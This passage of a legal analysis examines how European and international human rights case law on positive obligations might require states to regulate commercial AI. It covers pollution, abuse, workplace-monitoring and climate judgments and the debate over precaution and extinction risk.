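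The European Court of Human Rights pointed out in its overview of the year's cases that *Budayeva* distinguishes natural disasters from dangerous activities. States have more latitude over a disaster that nobody can control than over a danger that people create. AI clearly belongs in the second group, because a government can set conditions for an AI product, inspect the company that makes it or order the product withdrawn.

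It is unclear whether AI as such counts as a dangerous activity. The Court has applied the label to waste sites, nuclear tests and a reservoir in a region prone to typhoons. An AI system that controls a chemical plant resembles these, unlike one that drafts marketing emails. The same general-purpose model may do both, so a court would probably look at what the model can do and how people use it. The label would strengthen a claimant's case, but she does not strictly need it, because the basic duty covers any activity that may put life at stake.

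### Risk without proof of each injury

In *Öneryıldız* everyone knew where the danger came from. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, decided on 30 January 2025, the harm came from many sources, and nobody could trace a particular illness to any one of them. Criminal groups, businesses and individuals had spent decades illegally dumping, burying and burning hazardous waste in a part of Campania called the Terra dei Fuochi ("Land of Fires"). The area covers 90 municipalities with 2.9 million residents (Heri 2025, *Vindicating the ECtHR’s Role in Environmental Matters*).

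Prosecutors were investigating the dumping by the early 1990s. A parliamentary commission reported rising cancer rates in 1996, and two years later it urged the authorities to look for a link with the waste. Studies in 2004 and 2005 found more cancer in areas with illegal dumping but could not establish a definite cause. Italy relied on this uncertainty to argue that the applicants had not proved that the pollution had made them or their relatives ill.

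The European Court of Human Rights asked whether the applicants had faced a "real and imminent" risk to life. A risk is real if it is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable. Imminence concerns how close the threat is to the person, physically and in time. The applicants had lived for years in municipalities that Italy itself had identified as polluted, and the dumping had never stopped. These facts were enough to trigger the duty, and the Court did not require the applicants to show that a particular substance had caused a particular disease.

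The Court then took a precautionary approach. The general risk had long been known, so uncertainty about its precise effects on each applicant did not remove the duty to protect them, which included a duty to investigate. Otherwise a state could fail to investigate a danger and then use its own ignorance to deny any duty. The Court found that Italy had violated the right to life. The measures it told Italy to take included setting up an independent monitoring mechanism (European Court of Human Rights, *Judgment concerning Italy*, 2025).

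Heri calls this the first pollution case in which the Court found a violation of Article 2, the right to life, and notes that earlier environmental claims under that article had repeatedly failed because applicants could not prove causation. The judgment could help people who suffer similarly diffuse harm from AI. Suppose several studies found more self-harm among teenagers who used companion chatbots heavily. A mother might be unable to prove that a chatbot caused her son's death, but she could argue that the studies obliged the state to investigate and to protect users like him.

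A government would have good grounds to distinguish the case. The dumping was illegal and wholly unregulated, while most AI companies run lawful businesses. Nobody disputed that dioxins and heavy metals endanger health. As Heri observes, the Court was also judging decades of inaction after the fact, so the ruling does not settle how soon a state must respond to a new danger.

### The four factors

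Malaihollo and Lane identify four factors that determine how much effort the European and Inter-American courts expect from a state: its knowledge of the risk, the interests at stake, its capacity to act and its control over the source of the harm. The courts weigh these factors together by asking what a reasonable state would have done, so a risk that was hard to foresee may still require action if people could die. Malaihollo and Lane do not discuss AI, but their factors apply to it readily.

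**Knowledge.** Authorities may have actual knowledge of a risk or constructive knowledge, meaning that they ought to have known of it. Malaihollo and Lane list several kinds of evidence that the European Court accepts, including scientific research, official reports and a history of similar harm. A law regulating a risk is also evidence, because legislatures usually regulate risks they already know about. The EU's AI Act classes AI systems for recruitment as high-risk, so an EU member state could hardly claim to be unaware that such systems can discriminate. The European and Inter-American Courts both link knowledge to how immediate the danger is, and the Inter-American Court has held that awareness of a merely abstract danger does not by itself make a state responsible for failing to prevent a particular crime.

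**Interests at stake.** Courts expect more where life is at risk or where the people affected are vulnerable, such as children. A state should therefore react faster to evidence that chatbots encourage children to harm themselves than to evidence that they give adults poor restaurant recommendations. But protecting one right can damage another. Requiring companies to scan every private conversation for signs of suicidal thoughts might save some users, but it would intrude on the privacy of all of them. Courts look for a fair balance and do not require a state to violate other people's rights to meet its duty.

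**Capacity.** The duty must not impose a disproportionate burden. A small country without specialists cannot be expected to examine the inner workings of the most capable AI models, but it can still require local hospitals to check a diagnostic system before using it and to report errors. A lack of money does not excuse a state completely. The Inter-American Court treats a proper framework of government as the minimum, even where a state lacks the resources for particular measures.

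**Control.** This factor is the state's control over the source of the harm, not over the victim. The country where a developer has its headquarters and staff can usually do more about a model than a country whose residents only use it online. Control over the source does not by itself give the state obligations towards people abroad, because human rights treaties also require jurisdiction over the victim. More is expected of a state that supports or tolerates an activity, or that helped create the danger. A government that waived its safety rules to attract an AI company would find it harder to argue that the resulting risks were outside its control.

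Roma Tre University uses a slightly different list, which separates the likelihood of harm from its severity. This is useful for AI because a more likely harm can be less severe than an unlikely one. An automated hiring system may be quite likely to treat some applicants unfairly, while a model that helps someone make a biological weapon may be very unlikely to cause harm but could kill thousands of people if it did. A state has reason to act on both, but would need different evidence for each.

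### When companies hold the evidence

In *Öneryıldız*, the European Court of Human Rights observed that public authorities are often the only ones with enough knowledge to explain how a dangerous activity went wrong. With commercial AI, the developer usually knows more than the government because it has the test results, training records and user complaints. The government may see none of these unless the company publishes them or the law requires disclosure.

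If a state were responsible only for risks it knew about, it would have an incentive not to investigate. *Cannavacciuolo* partly addresses this problem. Once the early cancer studies raised what the European Court of Human Rights called "credible prima facie concerns", Italy should have been investigating further. For AI, this suggests that a company's secrecy excuses the state only until a reasonable authority would have started investigating.

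Suppose a developer's internal tests show that its medical chatbot often recommends the wrong drug doses for children. If nobody outside the company has reported a problem, the health regulator has no particular reason to know. Once several hospitals have reported overdoses, the regulator should ask for the test results. If it has no legal power to demand them, the state cannot easily use that as an excuse, because its duty to regulate includes giving regulators adequate powers.

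The duty has to have a limit, because officials cannot examine every version of every model, and after an accident it is easy to pick out the one warning that mattered from the thousands that did not. Under the *Osman* test, courts guard against this hindsight by considering what the authorities should have known at the time. A court applying the test to AI would need to consider how specific a warning was, who gave it and how easily officials could have checked it.

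Much of the relevant information is public or already in official hands, as the UN human rights office pointed out in 2026 about biased algorithms and automated errors. Governments have themselves acknowledged graver risks. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Two months earlier, the British deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Such statements make it difficult for a government to say later that nobody had thought of the danger, although they do not prove that it is real.

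Some governments also test models themselves. The United Kingdom set up a state institute to do this in 2023, now called the AI Security Institute. If its testers found that a model could break into a well-defended company network, the British government would have actual knowledge of that ability, even if the institute never published the result. If the institute did publish it, a court might hold that other governments ought to have known too. A court might also hold that governments ought to have known about risks reported in the evaluations that developers commonly release with new models.

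*Cannavacciuolo* contains a hint of this reasoning. The Court noted that in 2011 the US Navy issued precautions to its personnel around Naples, despite having little information from the Italian authorities. Italy could hardly plead a lack of evidence when a foreign navy had seen enough to take precautions.

A test result of this kind would rarely trigger the operational duty, because it shows what a model can do but does not identify an attacker or anyone in danger. It is much better evidence for the regulatory duty, which requires a state to ask who can obtain the model and what safeguards it has.

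### The argument from human extinction

The hardest case is a danger that may not exist. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states are already obliged to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They worry about a system more intelligent than people that pursues a badly chosen goal and nobody can correct or switch off. They do not claim this is likely. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but they accept that scientists disagree about whether the threat is real.

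Their legal argument starts from the precautionary principle, which calls for action before the science is certain. They say this is now a general principle of international law and covers dangerous technologies as well as the environment. In their view, it also shapes the right to life, so states must act against grave but uncertain threats to human life. Since AI may be such a threat, they conclude that states must regulate it, including when private companies develop it.

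Druzin and colleagues conclude that states have a duty to keep assessing the risks and to have laws that deter threats to life. They leave open what form regulation should take, and they do not argue that human rights law already requires a ban on advanced AI.

### How far precaution binds states

The argument holds only if precaution is a legal obligation and applies outside environmental law. International courts and other bodies have taken different positions on this.

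| Source | Subject | Position on precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992) | Environment | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage |
| World Trade Organization (WTO), *Hormones* (1998) | Food safety | Outside environmental law, the principle still awaits authoritative formulation |
| WTO, *Biotech Products* (2006) | Genetically modified products | No international court has authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law |
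| European Court, *Tătar v. Romania* (2009) | Industrial pollution | It supports a duty to assess risks and inform the public |
| International Court of Justice, *Pulp Mills* (2010) | River pollution | It may help to interpret a treaty but does not reverse the burden of proof |
| Law of the Sea Tribunal, seabed opinion (2011) | Deep-sea mining | It forms part of due diligence, and there is a trend towards making it customary law |
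| Inter-American Court, environment opinion (2017) | Environment and the right to life | States must act with precaution where serious and irreversible damage is possible |
| UN Human Rights Committee, General Comment 36 (2018) | Right to life | States should take a precautionary approach to environmental harm |
| Law of the Sea Tribunal, climate opinion (2024) | Greenhouse gases and the sea | States must apply the precautionary approach |

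Support for treating precaution as an obligation has clearly grown since the WTO rulings, but nearly all of it concerns the environment. The 2011 opinion best supports Druzin and colleagues on this point. In it, the tribunal advised that states sponsoring seabed mining must act on "plausible indications of potential risks", even where the scientific evidence is insufficient. However, the opinion was about a treaty regime for the deep seabed, and states have agreed no comparable regime for AI.

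Some lawyers think the precautionary principle only permits states to regulate. In the view of the international lawyer James Crawford, a state may regulate before the evidence is clear, and the principle can be read as justifying this. Such a permission would still help a government that restricted an AI product and faced a complaint from a trading partner. The government could cite the WTO's *Asbestos* ruling of 2001, which allows states to rely in good faith on respected minority opinion when they set health policy. But a citizen who wants to compel an unwilling government to regulate needs to show that it has an obligation to do so.

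*Tătar v. Romania* is a limited precedent for applying the precautionary principle in human rights law. In January 2000 a dam at a gold-processing plant near Baia Mare failed and released cyanide-contaminated water into the rivers. The European Court cited the principle in finding that Romania had failed to assess the plant's risks seriously or inform the people living nearby. It decided the case under Article 8, not the right to life. *Cannavacciuolo* later applied the same approach to the right to life, which strengthens the argument of Druzin and colleagues. In both cases, though, toxic substances had already escaped into the places where the applicants lived.

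### Must a developer prove its model safe?

A strong version of precaution would reverse the burden of proof, so a company would have to show its product was safe before selling it. Druzin and colleagues find this logical for AI because developers ought to understand their products better than anyone else. They cite Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, who reasoned in a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests that the party that creates a danger may hold most of the information about it.

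They concede that this version lacks sufficient international support, and *Pulp Mills* is the main obstacle. Argentina had sued Uruguay over paper-pulp mills on the river between them and argued that Uruguay should have to prove that the mills would not cause significant damage. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument, finding that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the treaty on the river but did not shift the burden of proof.

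That ruling leaves national legislatures free to impose such a burden. Many countries already require drug companies to prove that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and a parliament could adopt the same rule for some AI models. *Pulp Mills* undermines only the claim that international law already requires this. For now, someone who claims that a state must regulate a model would have to produce evidence of the risk, although after *Cannavacciuolo* she may not need to show how it would affect her personally.

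### From environmental hazards to AI

Druzin and colleagues give several reasons for extending the precautionary principle from pollution to software. States developed the principle to protect human life and health as well as nature, and they have since applied it to chemicals and biotechnology. Perhaps the closest parallel is a 2016 case about electronic cigarettes, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU legislature had to act once it was aware of serious scientific information about potential risks from a relatively new product. The right to life also covers threats that no human being controls, such as disease, so it would still apply if an AI system escaped its developer's control.

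Their reading of the right to life is less secure. They cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered a threat from rising seas 10 to 15 years away, as evidence that a danger need not be imminent. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders, though it did find violations of other rights. The decision shows that a distant threat can fall within the right to life, but also that a government may defend itself by pointing to the time it has left to act.

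Another difficulty is that the Court's test of a "sufficiently ascertainable" threat may exclude a danger whose very existence scientists still dispute. Druzin and colleagues themselves place extinction from AI in this category, which they separate from risks that scientists agree exist and risks whose likelihood is unclear. The waste in Campania was different because everyone accepted that the substances were dangerous, and the doubt concerned what they had done to particular people.

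State practice also offers little support for a duty to address human extinction. Druzin and colleagues criticize the EU's AI Act and the AI Convention because neither directly addresses it. If they are right, the omission weakens the claim that states already consider themselves bound to do so.

The argument may be stronger without the precautionary principle. On Malaihollo and Lane's account, a very serious possible harm can make up for a low degree of foreseeability, and no harm is more serious than extinction. A claimant could rely on this ordinary rule of due diligence, using official warnings and test results to show what governments know, without having to prove that precaution binds states outside environmental law. She could most plausibly demand that the state investigate. In *Cannavacciuolo*, Italy first had to assess the problem, and an assessment is a reasonable response to a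 danger that experts dispute. A duty to halt AI development would be much harder to derive from the same evidence.

### Certain benefits, speculative risks

Critics object that regulation would sacrifice real benefits to prevent an imaginary disaster. In a 2022 chapter quoted by Druzin and colleagues, *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, the legal scholar John McGinnis contrasts the "certainty of substantial benefits" with the lack of any consensus that the risk exists. He would postpone regulating this threat until regulators know more. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argued in 2019 that precaution would slow innovation and economic growth. They thought existing or more precise laws could deal with actual harms.

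These objections have some legal weight. If AI helps doctors detect cancer earlier, delaying it can also lead to deaths, and a court balancing the interests at stake would have to take that into account. The Rio Declaration itself requires only cost-effective measures. If any conceivable chance of extinction were enough to trigger a duty, governments would have to restrict a great deal of scientific research on very little evidence.

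Druzin and colleagues reply by drawing on Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar whom opponents of precaution often cite. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he criticised the precautionary principle as paralysing because regulating and not regulating both carry risks. But he made an exception for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. For these he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators should leave a large margin of safety and choose the least costly way of achieving it.

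Sunstein's principle shows that precaution can take costs into account. Under it, a government would start with cheaper measures, such as independent testing and compulsory incident reports, and would need stronger reasons for a ban. Sunstein was recommending a policy, so his principle does not show that states have a legal duty.

McGinnis's advice to wait also has a practical flaw, because regulators will not necessarily learn more with time if the companies hold the evidence and no law requires them to share it. Waiting could also be dangerous if people had no second chance to correct a mistake. Small island states made this argument in the 1991 climate negotiations, where Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, said of conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The science was less settled then than it is today.

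## What the European Court of Human Rights requires

A state must respond once it knows, or ought to know, that private parties are endangering people's rights. Over four decades, the European Court of Human Rights has set out what an adequate response includes in cases about sexual abuse, a steelworks, deep-sea divers and office messages. None of these cases concerned a company's AI system, so the requirements it set apply to commercial AI only by analogy.

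Judge Saadet Yüksel said at a seminar in January 2025 that the European Court of Human Rights had not yet heard a case directly about AI and human rights, but that one was likely (proceedings published by the Court as *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). That December, Judge Arnfinn Bårdsen wrote in Verfassungsblog's *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights* (2025) that none of the Court's key judgments on digital technology concerned AI as such. He expects cases to reach the Court only after national authorities have applied their own AI rules, and expects the Court to decide them one at a time, starting from its existing judgments.

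In the closest judgments, the applicants complained about what the state itself had done, not about its failure to protect them from a company. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the police used facial recognition to find a man who had staged a solo protest on the Moscow metro. Brussels Signal's *European Court of Human Rights rules vulgar online insults against officials fall* (2026) describes a Georgian case about a fine for a TikTok user named Miladze. The judges gave weight to the app's recommendation engine, which pushes short, emotional clips to people who never looked for them.

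### Adequate criminal and civil law

States must have laws that deter serious harm between private people. The leading case is *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985). Miss Y, who had a mental disability, lived in a privately run children's home. In December 1977, just after she turned sixteen, the director's son-in-law forced her to have sex with him. The Dutch offence that best fitted the facts could be prosecuted only if the victim herself complained. The police thought she was incapable of doing so, and her father could not complain for her because she was already sixteen. A Dutch appeal court acknowledged the gap in the law but would not fill it by interpreting the criminal code against the suspect.

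The Dutch government argued that it could choose its own means of protection, and that Miss Y could have sued the man for damages or sought an injunction. The Court agreed that states may in principle choose their means and that criminal law is not always necessary, but held that only criminal law would effectively deter attacks of this kind. The Netherlands had therefore violated Article 8, the right to respect for private life. The Netherlands had already passed a law to close the gap, and the law took effect six days after the judgment, according to the Committee of Ministers' *Resolution DH (89) 3*. The Committee represents the Council of Europe's member governments and supervises how states carry out the Court's judgments.

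AI can open a similar gap. Suppose a statute forbids sharing intimate photographs without consent, and a man uses an image generator to make a realistic nude picture of a colleague, then shares it without her consent. If the national courts hold that the picture is not a photograph, he goes unpunished, although the legislature meant to protect people like her. *X and Y* suggests that the legislature would have to amend the statute, at least if the abuse is serious.

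Governments may reply that technology changes faster than parliaments can legislate, as Finland did in the European Court of Human Rights case *K.U. v. Finland* (2008). In March 1999 someone placed an advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, with a link to his picture, claiming that he wanted an intimate relationship with a boy of his age or older. A man wrote to him and offered to meet. The police asked the internet provider to identify the person who had placed the advertisement, but it refused, citing confidentiality. The Finnish courts could not order disclosure for an offence as minor as malicious misrepresentation.

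Finland asked the Court to consider the law in the social context of the time, when internet use was only beginning to grow rapidly. The judges accepted that a positive obligation must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the legislature. But they found it was well known by 1999 that criminals could exploit the internet's anonymity. The Council of Europe had adopted a recommendation on computer crime ten years earlier. The boy's right to claim damages from the provider was not enough, because he needed a way to identify the person who had placed the advertisement. A 2004 law gave the courts the missing power, but it came too late for him, and the Court held that Finland had violated Article 8.

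*K.U.* applies almost directly to an online image generator. If someone uses one to make sexual images of a schoolgirl, the company's account records may be the only evidence of who did it, and the police need a legal power to obtain them. The case is less helpful if the offender downloaded a model and ran it on his own computer, because no company would have a record of what he made. The police would still have to investigate in other ways, such as tracing who first posted the images.

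### Investigating online abuse

*Volodina v. Russia (No. 2)* (2021), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned Valeriya Volodina, who had left a violent partner referred to as S. In June 2016 someone took over her social media account, uploaded her intimate photographs and a picture of her passport, and added her 12-year-old son's classmates and teacher as friends. Her brother told the police that S. had admitted hacking her email.

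Police in three regions passed the file between them for months and did not open a criminal investigation until March 2018. By then, new fake profiles had begun to appear. She also reported death threats and a GPS tracker she had found in her bag. The police eventually established that S. had created fake profiles and published the photographs, but the two-year limitation period had expired, and they closed the case at his request.

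The Court found that Russian law was adequate for these particular acts. It made breach of privacy a crime and also provided civil remedies, which might have been enough for less serious acts. Russia violated Article 8 because the police did not apply the law properly. They did not promptly secure the phone numbers and internet addresses behind the profiles, and they never considered how to protect Volodina from further abuse. She also could not apply to a court for a protection order herself.

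The Court enforced this duty again in *Bazhenov and Others v. Russia* (2025), finding a violation because the authorities had not responded adequately when people spread the applicants' private data without consent. The case also involved discrimination based on sexual orientation.

AI makes this kind of abuse easier, because one person can produce hundreds of fake profiles, cloned voice messages or sexual images in an afternoon. The duty to investigate stays the same, but delay does more damage if companies soon delete their usage records. A state also can't meet its duty by leaving the problem to the companies. The Court ruled against Russia even though Volodina told it that the platforms had removed the fake profiles as soon as she reported them.

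### Supervising an industry

Most AI harm will come from ordinary businesses rather than from criminals whom the police can look for, so the Court's pollution cases are a better guide to states' duties than its cases on abuse.

Nadezhda Fadeyeva lived about 450 metres from one of Russia's largest steelworks, in the town of Cherepovets. The state had privatised the plant in 1993. Russian rules required a housing-free buffer zone around it, and levels of several toxic substances in the air near her flat regularly exceeded legal limits. A Russian court accepted that she was entitled to move out of the zone, but the authorities only put her on a waiting list.

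In *Fadeyeva v. Russia* (2005), the Court asked whether the state could reasonably have been expected to prevent or end the harm. It found that the authorities were able to do so, because they knew about the pollution and could set conditions for running the plant. The Court took into account the plant's economic importance and the fall in its emissions. But Russia had offered Fadeyeva no effective help to move, and it could not show that it had adequately regulated the plant in the interests of people living nearby. The Court found a violation of Article 8, but it did not order Russia to close the plant, and it thought that requiring Russia to give her free housing would go too far.

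Like most AI companies, the plant in *Fadeyeva* was a private business that the state allowed to operate. Suppose a health ministry sets a maximum error rate for software that decides which patients a hospital sees first, and its inspectors find year after year that one product exceeds it. If the ministry neither orders the developer to correct the product nor stops hospitals from using it, the patients could rely on *Fadeyeva*. They would have to prove that the errors seriously affected their health or private life, since the Court does not treat every nuisance as a violation.

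Russia's own standards helped to prove the case against it. But a government would not be legally safer without standards where lives are at risk, because *Öneryıldız* requires adequate rules for dangerous activities.

### Safety information that companies keep secret

A diver who comes up too quickly can develop decompression sickness, so diving companies use tables that show how slowly their divers must ascend. In the North Sea oil industry of the 1970s and 1980s, companies had different tables and kept them confidential. Companies whose tables allowed faster ascents had a commercial advantage. The Norwegian authorities let this continue until they introduced standard tables in 1990. By then many divers had suffered lasting damage to their health.

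In *Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013), the Court rejected most of the divers' complaints, including the complaint that Norway had failed to protect their lives. But it held that Norway had violated Article 8 by not ensuring that the divers received essential information about the companies' decompression tables. Experts disagreed at the time about the long-term effects of decompression, which the Court considered a reason for greater caution. It found that the authorities should have made the companies be open about their tables, so that divers could assess the risk and decide whether to accept it.

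The Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for government officials, cites *Vilnes* to support the view that the public's right to information also covers risks that have not yet materialised. If a developer's tests show that its mental health chatbot often gives dangerous answers to suicidal teenagers, the state may therefore have to make the company warn users and parents before anyone dies.

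The divers were entitled to the information they needed to judge the danger. For a chatbot, that might mean test results and known faults, but it would not include the source code. A government could also point out that Norway authorised the diving operations and was responsible for the divers' safety, whereas few governments authorise chatbots.

### Monitoring at work

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for more than a week, then confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate exchanges with his fiancée. The company dismissed him for personal use of the internet at work, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

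Because the employer was a private company, the question in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) was whether the Romanian courts had protected him adequately. The Grand Chamber, which consists of 17 judges and hears the most important cases, held by 11 votes to 6 that they had not. An employer may restrict private messages, but its instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". The judges did not insist that every state pass a special law on monitoring. They did require national authorities to ensure that workers have safeguards against abuse, and they listed what a national court should examine:

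- whether the employer told the worker beforehand that it might monitor messages, and how
- how much it monitored, and whether it read the messages or only recorded when and to whom the worker sent them
- whether it had legitimate reasons, which must be stronger if it read the messages
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what happened to the worker as a result, and how the employer used what it found
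- whether the worker had adequate safeguards, above all against the employer reading messages without warning.

These criteria suit AI monitoring fairly well. If a company buys software that reads all staff messages and scores each employee's "engagement", a vague notice that it "uses AI" would probably fail the first criterion. Even if no person reads the messages, the software still analyses what they say, and it covers far more of them than a person could.

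The list is less helpful when software draws conclusions from harmless data. A system might infer from an employee's typing speed and breaks that she is pregnant or ill, without anyone reading a private message. A court could still apply Article 8, which protects health information, but it would have to consider both what the employer looked at and what it could deduce.

### Targets and follow-through

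In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the Court examined the content of a government's policy much more closely. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four individual women complained that their government was doing too little about climate change. Heatwaves are particularly dangerous for older women. The Grand Chamber held by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated Article 8 because it had missed its earlier greenhouse gas targets and had not set a limit on its remaining emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise.

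The judges set out what a state's climate policy must contain. Each requirement has a possible counterpart for AI.

| What the Court requires on climate | What a state might do about AI |
|---|---|
| Set a timetable for reaching carbon neutrality and an overall limit on remaining emissions | Decide what level of risk to people it will not accept from AI systems |
| Set intermediate targets | Fix dates by which companies must meet testing standards |
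| Provide evidence of whether it has met the targets | Publish the results of inspections and the number of serious incidents |
| Keep the targets up to date, using the best available evidence | Revise the standards when new models gain dangerous abilities |
| Act in good time and consistently | Enforce the deadlines instead of repeatedly postponing them |

A lawyer should use this analogy with caution. Governments can measure greenhouse gases in tonnes, and scientists broadly agree on how much warming a tonne causes, but nobody has a comparable unit for the risk from AI. The Court also stressed that it was adapting its approach to the features of climate change. The judgment therefore gives stronger support to a duty to make and carry out a plan than to any particular limit on AI.

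The ruling on standing, meaning who may bring a complaint, was also new. The Court rejected the complaints of the four individual women because they did not meet the test for victim status, which required them to show that climate change affected them with high intensity and that they had a pressing need for individual protection. The association did not have to show that its members met this test. It could complain because it was lawfully established, aimed to defend people against climate change, and was genuinely able to represent those affected.

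A digital rights organisation might seek similar standing where an AI system does a little harm to millions of people, none of whom has enough at stake to complain alone. The Court may well refuse, because it justified the exception by the special nature of climate change and, in *Cannavacciuolo* the following year, declined to extend it to associations that complained about toxic waste.

### The margin of appreciation

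States have a margin of appreciation in choosing how to meet their obligations because national authorities are in principle better placed than an international court to judge local needs and conditions, as the Council of Europe explains in its handbook. The margin is generally wide where governments regulate business.

In *Hatton and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003), people living near Heathrow Airport complained that night flights kept them awake. The Grand Chamber found no violation of Article 8, because the government had studied the problem and could reasonably weigh the residents' sleep against the economic value of the flights. A government could defend relatively light rules for an AI product in a similar way if it had commissioned research on the product and consulted the people affected before choosing them.

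The margin of appreciation is narrower when an especially intimate part of private life is affected. A state would have less latitude over a companion chatbot that records users' sexual confidences than over one that recommends films. A serious threat also narrows the margin, and the Council of Europe concludes that it "could be significantly limited" where AI systems present serious risks to human rights.

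The margin also shrinks when a few people bear a heavy burden for everyone else's benefit. For example, a navigation app might send heavy traffic down one residential street to save thousands of other drivers a few minutes. The handbook cites *Dubetska and Others v. Ukraine* (2011) for the rule that the state must justify such a burden with detailed and rigorous data.

Changes in other countries can also reduce a state's latitude. In *K.U.*, the European Court of Human Rights said it must respond to "any evolving convergence as to the standards to be achieved". The EU's AI Act applies in 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 member states. As those states put the Act into practice, the other 19 may find it harder to defend having no rules on the same systems.

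Finally, the Court said in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008) that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technologies "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance". *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a background paper by the Court's staff that by its own account does not bind the Court, opens with this sentence. Claimants could use it against countries such as the United Kingdom and France, which promote themselves as leaders in AI. But *S. and Marper* was about the British police keeping the DNA and fingerprints of people who had not been convicted. Nobody knows yet whether the Court would apply the same idea to a government that encourages private developers.

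In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court gave Switzerland little discretion over whether to pursue serious emission cuts, but wide discretion over how to make them. If the Court took the same approach to AI, a state might have to prevent discrimination by hiring software but could choose between licensing, audits and heavy fines.

### The rights of companies and users

Companies can complain to the Court when a protective measure interferes with their own rights. Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 protects a company's property, including its intellectual property, and Article 10 protects its freedom of expression.

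The Council of Europe notes that a duty to inform the public could conflict with a developer's intellectual property, and that national courts and regulators would have to weigh the two. Its Committee of Ministers took a firmer position in a 2020 recommendation on algorithmic systems, which states that trade secrets should not prevent transparency or effective human rights impact assessments. One practical compromise is to let a regulator inspect the model in confidence and publish only what people need to judge its dangers.

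Freedom of expression is harder to assess because no judgment settles whether a chatbot's output counts as its developer's speech. Even if it does, the right has limits. According to a summary by the Ukrainian Judiciary, a Portuguese television company used two people's images without their consent. Portugal's Supreme Court ordered it to pay them €40,000 and remove the video, and the European Court unanimously found that this did not violate the company's freedom of expression. A company that published a humiliating deepfake (a realistic fake image or video) of a real person could expect a similar result. In the Georgian case, TikTok's recommendation engine also counted in favour of the restriction, according to Brussels Signal.

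Users' rights to privacy and expression often depend on anonymity. In *K.U.*, the Court called these rights primary considerations but held that they must sometimes yield to the prevention of crime and the protection of other people. It left the legislature to reconcile these interests. A law that lets a court order a company to identify one suspected offender is clearly consistent with this reasoning. Requiring everyone to prove their identity before using a chatbot would need a much stronger justification, because it would affect millions of people under no suspicion.

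### The danger of overregulation

A protective duty without clear limits could lead governments to regulate too much, because officials whose state can lose a case for doing too little have a reason to ban or monitor more than they need to. The Dutch government argued in *X and Y* that going too far to protect people with mental disabilities could lead to "unacceptable paternalism" and interfere with their right to a sexual life. A government that barred all adults from using companion chatbots because some users become dependent on them would face a similar objection. A government might also use its duty to protect people from fake images as an excuse to suppress political satire.

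Tim Eicke, the British judge who cast the only vote against the Article 8 ruling in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, thought the majority had exceeded the proper limits of treaty interpretation. He also warned that lawsuits over the new duty could distract governments from fighting climate change. An AI regulator with few technical experts could be similarly distracted from its work if it had to defend each of its choices in court.

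The Convention limits protective measures as well as requiring them. A restriction on privacy or expression must have a clear basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. People and companies can challenge a restriction that fails any of these tests. The duty to protect must not impose a disproportionate burden on the state, and the Court usually lets the state choose the measure. Even in *X and Y*, where the Court insisted on criminal law, it left the drafting to the Dutch legislature.

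This reply is more convincing for some duties than for others. Finland could see that it lacked a specific power, the power to make a provider identify a suspect. A government trying to prevent emotional dependence on chatbots has no clear way to tell when it has done enough, so it may well overregulate to be safe. The Convention's protection against excessive rules can also come too late. A small developer might have to obey a disproportionate rule for years, or go out of business, before the Court decides its case.

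### The Council of Europe's handbook

The Steering Committee for Human Rights (CDDH), a Council of Europe committee of government representatives, adopted the handbook on human rights and AI in November 2025. Most of it is about AI in public services, such as courts, policing and health care, but it also has a chapter on business.

The Council of Europe's handbook applies the Court's existing tests to AI. It suggests that a state could be responsible for failing to deal with biased algorithms or opaque automated decisions if it could reasonably have been expected to act. Authorities should assess the risks before they make decisions about a business, such as granting it a licence, and they may also have to amend inadequate laws. Under *E. and Others v. the United kingdom* (2002), which the handbook cites, it is enough that the state failed to take reasonably available measures with a real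 prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. The claimant need not prove that these measures would certainly have prevented it.

In its boldest statement, the handbook chapter (also online as the Council of Europe's *Positive obligations under the ECHR and the ESC*) says that states must protect people from violations by companies through mandatory corporate human rights due diligence, effective regulation and oversight throughout the life of an AI system. The handbook cites no judgment for this statement. Regulation and oversight follow readily from *Fadeyeva* and *Öneryıldız*, but in neither case did the Court say that a state must pass a law requiring companies to carry out human rights due diligence.

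The handbook's own account of soft law is more cautious. In the Council of Europe's *Relevant non-binding instruments*, it relies on a 2016 Committee of Ministers recommendation that states should "encourage or, where appropriate, require" corporate human rights due diligence. That wording lets a government only encourage due diligence where it considers a legal requirement inappropriate. The statement about mandatory corporate due diligence is therefore best read as the committee's view of good practice, which the Court has not yet adopted.

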